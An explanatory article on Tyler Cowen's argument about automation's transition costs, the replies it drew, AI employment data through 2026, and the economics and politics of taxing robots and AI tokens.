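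Some of the harms he had in mind were political. He argued that socialist ideologies arose largely in response to economic disruption, and that Marx became influential because he described that disruption vividly, though Marx failed to see that capitalism would eventually raise living standards. Marx's ideas then influenced the Soviet Union, Communist China and the Khmer Rouge. Cowen thought fascism was arguably a partial response to industrialisation as well. He also attributed farm subsidies to the decline of farm work. These subsidies cost the United States more than $20 billion a year and took up an estimated 38 per cent of the European Union's budget, although farms provided only about 2 per cent of jobs. He thought governments might similarly spend centuries protecting jobs that automation had made obsolete.

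Cowen's conclusion was still "full steam ahead", and he added that he might have felt the same in the late eighteenth century. In the column he argued against complacency about automation, but he never suggested slowing it down.

### The replies

The economist David Henderson replied on Econlib within days, agreeing with the conclusion but rejecting most of the pessimism. He wrote that growth of 22 per cent in 71 years was not much, but that consumption had grown even more slowly in the centuries before. One of his readers, Mark Bahner, calculated from the economist Brad DeLong's figures that world output per head grew by 0.2 per cent a year or less in each century from 1400 to 1800.

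If 0.28 per cent was slightly better than normal for the time, slow growth in consumption is poor evidence that machines hurt workers. But this objection doesn't explain the fall in wages, which Henderson played down as "not close to horrible" when expressed as a yearly rate. A yearly rate makes a long decline look small, yet someone who started work in 1770 could have gone forty years without a real-terms pay rise.

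Henderson's other statistical objections concerned the modern figures. He argued that official price indices mismeasure inflation, that households had shrunk by 3 per cent since about 2000, and that low-income immigrants could lower the average even if everyone already in the country was better off. These are fair reasons to doubt that Americans were already going through something like the 1780s, but they have no bearing on what happened in that decade.

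Readers on both sites raised population growth, which may be the most serious problem for Cowen's argument. One commenter on Marginal Revolution noted that England's population more than doubled between 1760 and 1831. If the number of workers grew faster than the economy could equip them, wages would have suffered regardless of automation's effect. Henderson thought the contrast with the present was weaker than it looked, because by his figures Britain's population grew by about 1 per cent a year in the century after 1761 and America's grew by 0.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2013. Still, a modern economy can probably absorb that growth more easily.

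War raises the same difficulty. Cowen himself said that war had held wages down, and that avoiding a major war was the big policy lesson of the period. The more of the lost wages war and population account for, the less anyone can learn about automation from the Industrial Revolution. Neither Cowen nor Henderson tried to separate the causes.

Alberto Mingardi, also writing on Econlib, disputed the political history. He argued that socialism never became truly revolutionary in England, the country that industrialised with perhaps the least government interference, but did in Russia and China before they had industrialised. This is a strong objection to the claim that industrialisation led to the Soviet Union, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that disruption makes radical ideas popular. One of Mingardi's readers pointed to the mass support for socialism among industrial workers across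 much of Europe. Henderson observed that farm subsidies came to about 0.1 per cent of American GDP, so "poison" was too strong a word.

In Mother Jones in 2013, Kevin Drum accepted Cowen's account of the past but expected the new transition to be much shorter. British workers began to share in the gains after fifty years, but Drum thought that fifty years from 2013 machines would be able to do nearly all human work, so the wage gains would never arrive. Henderson and Mingardi thought Cowen was too gloomy. Drum's argument implies that he was too optimistic, because it disputes the "splendid" long run that justified full steam ahead.

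Comparative advantage is only a partial answer to Drum. It implies that people would still have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on the price. Much therefore depends on whether machines end up doing nearly everything, and in these pieces Cowen mostly assumed they would not.

### AI and jobs up to 2026

Ten years after their first estimate, Frey and Osborne (2023) asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated what machines could do. They conceded that AI could now handle many online social interactions, as well as creative work that recombines existing ideas. But they expected their original bottlenecks to automation to persist without major breakthroughs, and they suspected that language models might already be close to their limits.

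That last guess now looks wrong. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, describe robots that recover after dropping an object, language models that outscore people on tests of emotional intelligence, and a Spotify announcement that most of its developers now review AI-written code instead of writing their own.

Frey and Osborne's revised view of wages may prove more useful. Automation can hurt workers without putting anyone out of a job. Frey and Osborne compared generative AI with the arrival of Uber, when satellite navigation meant that drivers no longer had to know a city's streets. More people could do the work, and drivers' hourly earnings dropped by about 10 per cent, though the number of jobs didn't fall. They expected generative AI to have a similar effect on writers and designers, helping novices and putting pressure on established workers.

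So far, the employment figures show no general collapse. Broady and her colleagues, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared jobs and wages from 2019 to 2024 with scores for how well Microsoft's Copilot assistant could help with each occupation's tasks. Employment rose by 4 per cent in the highest-scoring occupations, though it slipped slightly in the final year, and fell by about 1 per cent in the lowest-scoring ones. Average wages rose by 22 per cent in the first group and 25 per cent in the second, but American consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over the same years, so neither group gained much in real terms.

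The old Oxford probabilities were a slightly better guide to which jobs would shrink. Among the occupations that Broady and colleagues could match, those at high risk lost an average of 3 per cent of their jobs and those at medium risk lost 6 per cent, both worse than the low-risk group. Telemarketers lost 51 per cent and switchboard operators 47 per cent. The high-risk group's average loss would have been about 6 per cent without one occupation, models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent. In 2023, Frey and Osborne had singled out fashion models as an early success of their method, because companies were generating digital ones in large numbers.

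These figures stop in 2024 and include the pandemic, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the most capable systems. Evidence from 2026 is more worrying but harder to interpret. American employers announced 300,749 job cuts in the first four months of the year, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm suggested that even where AI was not replacing technology workers, companies were spending the money for their jobs on AI. But announced cuts don't include hiring elsewhere, and companies cut staff for many reasons. A few years of data also can't settle a claim about a transition lasting decades. Cowen's signature on the statement with Krugman and Stiglitz suggests that he still takes the danger seriously.

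## What did Cowen conclude about taxing robots?

Cowen reached no verdict on taxing robots. In a short post in March 2017, he worked out when such a tax might help workers more than a wage subsidy would, but said he didn't know whether those conditions held and left the choice to his readers. A month earlier, he had warned of heavy transition costs from automation but still favoured going "full steam ahead".

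### Gates's proposal

Bill Gates had suggested the tax in an interview with the news site Quartz in February 2017. Governments tax a worker's income, so he thought a robot that takes over the same work should logically be taxed at a similar level. According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *Bill Gates*, he wanted to slow automation at least temporarily and to pay for jobs that suit people, such as looking after the elderly and working with children in schools. He expected robots to take over warehouse work and driving within 20 years, and feared that many of these jobs would disappear at about the same time. He was vague about the form of the tax. According to *Taxing robots?* (2017), a review of the debate by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, he suggested that some of the money could come from the profits of saving labour and some from a tax on the robots themselves.

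European politicians had already discussed the idea. In *Taxing robots?*, the Yale economist Robert Shiller traced it to a May 2016 draft report by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament. She suggested that companies might have to report how much robotics and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could tax them accordingly. On 16 February 2017 the Parliament called for EU-wide rules on robots but rejected a tax on robot owners to fund retraining for displaced workers. The robotics industry welcomed the decision.

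### Cowen's analysis

In *Should we tax robots?*, on Marginal Revolution, Cowen assumed that the government already raised the right amount of money, which would probably require some taxes on capital, including robots. He then asked whether there was a case, apart from raising revenue, for an extra tax on robots, by which he meant capital that substitutes especially easily for human labour.

An argument for taxing robots needs a reason to slow the replacement of workers. Cowen mentioned two: a fairer distribution of income and "externalities from a happy human being", meaning roughly that other people benefit when someone has satisfying work. He accepted these for the sake of argument and asked whether they favoured taxing robots or subsidising wages. Gates's plan to pay for care jobs doesn't help answer that question, since a government could pay for those jobs with any tax.

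Cowen thought the main issue was incidence, meaning who ends up bearing a tax or gaining from a subsidy, regardless of who formally pays or receives it. His example was the Earned Income Tax Credit, through which the US government tops up the earnings of low-paid workers. The credit makes more people want these jobs, so employers can fill them at lower wages and capture part of the subsidy.

How much they capture depends on elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity demanded or supplied changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. For a small subsidy, and ignoring minus signs, the standard formula is:

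workers' share = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Cowen gave no figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose the subsidy is $2 an hour and the supply elasticity is 1, so that 1 per cent more pay increases the labour supplied by 1 per cent. If the demand elasticity is 0.3, workers keep 0.3/1.3 of the subsidy, or about $0.46 an hour, and employers gain the other $1.54 through lower wages. If the demand elasticity is 1, workers keep $1. Workers keep less in the first case because employers want few extra workers even at lower pay, so wages must fall further to create enough jobs for everyone the subsidy attracts.

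A robot tax helps workers differently, by making the alternative to hiring them more expensive. If demand for robots is elastic, even a small tax shifts a lot of work away from robots, and some of that work goes to people. Inelastic demand for labour helps workers here, because employers who need more staff will accept higher wages. With the same illustrative numbers, if employers want 1 per cent more labour at the old wage, wages rise by about 0.77 per cent when the demand elasticity is 0.3, but only by 0.5 per cent when it is 1. Cowen therefore thought a robot tax would work best when demand for robots is elastic and demand for labour is inelastic, unless differences in supply cancelled the effect. Employers would do worse than under a wage subsidy.

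He also noted that employers who give up robots don't have to hire workers at home instead. They might use more natural resources, for example by moving production abroad and paying for the energy to ship the goods back. A wage subsidy for domestic workers avoids this problem because it makes them cheaper relative to foreign labour and fuel as well as robots.

The conditions that favour a robot tax may also be temporary. Once robots can do nearly everything a worker does, a small change in wages makes employers switch between the two, so demand for labour becomes elastic too. Workers then keep more of a wage subsidy, and the robot tax loses its advantage. Cowen concluded that anyone who wants the tax may have to introduce it soon, "precisely when it does not seem needed". Voters would be hard to persuade, because they are most likely to demand a robot tax after the jobs have gone.

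Cowen did not endorse the tax. He wrote that in problems of this kind "just about any result is possible", and ended by telling readers to decide for themselves.

### Summers, Shiller and the definition of a robot

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary whose column Cowen linked to, firmly opposed the tax, calling it "protectionism against progress". He saw no reason to single out robots when many other innovations also let people produce more with less labour. Innovators capture only a small part of the benefit of their work, because competitors copy it, so he thought there was as much of a case for subsidising new technology as for taxing it. A high enough tax would also stop people building robots at all. Summers thought society would do better to enjoy the extra output and protect displaced workers through taxes and transfers.

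That last objection is convincing only if governments make the transfers, and Shiller doubted they would. He argued that steeper income taxes and a basic income lacked broad support, and that many people find handouts demeaning. He also argued that past tax increases on the rich had mostly come in wartime and hadn't lasted. A moderate robot tax, perhaps a temporary one, might last longer because it fits people's sense of justice. He wanted the revenue to fund wage insurance for people who had to change careers.

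Shiller also compared the tax to the one on alcohol, which discourages drinking more gently than Prohibition did. This comparison is less persuasive because heavy drinking harms the people around the drinker, while a robot that puts someone out of work may also make goods cheaper for everyone else. His political argument is better, though it depends on a guess about what voters will tolerate.

Shiller acknowledged that critics found "robot" hard to define. Cowen's definition works in an economic model but would be hard for a tax inspector to apply, because the same machine can replace workers in one firm and make them more productive in another. The economics columnist Noah Smith made this objection to Gates in 2017, and preferred cutting payroll taxes or spreading income from capital more widely. According to Bruegel, the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis expected manufacturers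 to avoid a robot tax by building the AI into other machinery, which would force governments to tax all capital goods or abandon the tax.

One of Cowen's readers pointed out that Fairfax County, Virginia, already had a similar tax. It taxed business equipment, from machine tools to desks, every year at $4.57 per $100 of assessed value. Such a tax avoids the need to define a robot, but it also falls on equipment that makes workers more productive.

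### What formal models found

The MIT economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning later calculated how big a robot tax should be in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018). If a government could give the right lump sum to each person, or tax every kind of labour at its own rate, it could redistribute income without interfering with production, and the best robot tax would be zero. That result supports Summers. But the paper assumes, more realistically, that a government can tax income but can't set a different rate for each type of worker. A robot tax is then useful because it changes what different workers earn before income tax.

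An extra robot widens the gaps between wages. Suppose the government adjusts income tax so that people at each level of the wage distribution are as well off as before. People then work slightly less, and the government collects less income tax. The best robot tax equals the revenue lost for each extra dollar spent on robots. Using a single labour supply elasticity *e*, the formula is approximately:

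*t* = ∫ *τ*(*z*) × [*x*(*z*)/*R*] × [*e*/(1 + *e*)] × *g*(*z*) d*z*

Here *z* is a position in the wage distribution, *τ* is the marginal income tax rate there, *x* is earnings and *R* is total spending on robots. The last term, *g*, is the percentage by which wage gaps widen when the number of robots rises by 1 per cent. Using the formula requires no separate judgement about how much inequality matters, because the calculation leaves the distribution of well-being unchanged.

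Costinot and Werning used Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on American industrial robots to estimate the effect on wages. Their 2018 draft put the best tax at 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's price. Their April 2022 revision (Costinot and Werning, 2022) raised the range to 3.8 to 6.4 per cent, with a main estimate of 4.28 per cent. MIT's news article *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) still gave the older range that December. The tax is small on either estimate, and Werning described people who imagine a steep one as "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

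These figures are a poor guide to the right tax on modern AI because they come from factory robots before 2008. The model also leaves out the benefits that innovators can't capture, which Summers thought might justify a subsidy. Costinot and Werning found that the robot tax could be very large if income tax was badly set. In one simulation, a government that cared only about the poorest people but could not change a flat 27 per cent income tax would choose a robot tax of about 126 per cent. Reforming income tax as well would do far more good than the robot tax alone.

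Costinot and Werning's work partly supports Cowen's paradox. In a simple version of their model, the best tax falls as robots improve, even though inequality rises, because each additional robot does less to widen wage gaps. That is a case for taxing robots more heavily early on, though for a different reason from Cowen's. Cowen also thought elastic demand for robots favoured the tax, but in this model it lowers the best rate, because firms give up a larger number of useful machines for the same effect on wages. Cowen mostly asked how much workers would gain, while Costinot and Werning also counted the lost production.

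In more recent models, the effects of a robot tax depend on its design and on who competes with the machines. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds that a charge on each unit of automation changes a firm's decision to automate, but a proportional tax on profits does not. The same number of robots maximizes a firm's profit whether it keeps 80 per cent of that profit or all of it. If this is right, the part of Gates's tax that came from profits would raise revenue without slowing automation. The result assumes that the tax falls evenly on all profits, but real tax codes have special deductions for equipment.

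*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) even finds a case for subsidising AI. In its model, which has cognitive and manual workers, a subsidy is best when the government's main constraint is that cognitive workers might choose to earn less to get the lighter taxes meant for manual workers. The subsidy makes sense if AI holds down cognitive workers' pay and so narrows the gap between the two groups. If AI is advanced enough, the constraint may apply to manual workers instead, and a subsidy may no longer be best.

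### Proposals in 2026

Gates returned to the idea in an August 2026 essay, this time proposing to tax AI tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, as well as robots. He pointed out that American employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot's cost immediately (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). Research discussed in *Automation and Taxation* (2021) had also found that the US tax system favoured capital. Gates replied that his critics overlooked the wider value of work, and that with so much innovation "we'll be able to afford a little inefficiency".

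If the tax system already favours machines, a government could correct that by taxing labour and capital more equally, without having to define a robot. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists this option separately from a robot tax or a token tax. He also cites the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who say that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so replacing workers could cause a large budget shortfall. Cowen had set that problem aside, but it is now one of the main arguments for taxing AI.

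Defining what to tax has not become easier. One expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asked what counts as one robot, and thought a token was just as hard to define. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to distinguish between AI services that people consume and AI that firms use for production, a distinction Korinek treats in *Future tax policy* as essential to taxing AI sensibly. A token tax that ignored it would fall on both a chatbot used for fun and software that helps a company make medicines. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, opposes special taxes on AI and favours broader taxes on consumption and changes to unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of training.

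Several members of Congress have made proposals anyway. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in September 2026 that would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies. Bramwell (2026) reported in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* that the money would go to programmes for workers and higher unemployment benefits. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. In 2017, Varoufakis proposed a similar alternative to a robot tax, a public trust that would own part of every newly listed company and pay everyone a dividend.

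A House bill from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee takes the opposite approach to Cowen's on timing. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that major AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever was greater, while unemployment was 5 per cent or less. The rates would rise with unemployment. This makes sense as a way to fund new jobs when people need them, but if the aim is to slow the replacement of workers, Cowen's reasoning suggests that the higher rates might come too late.
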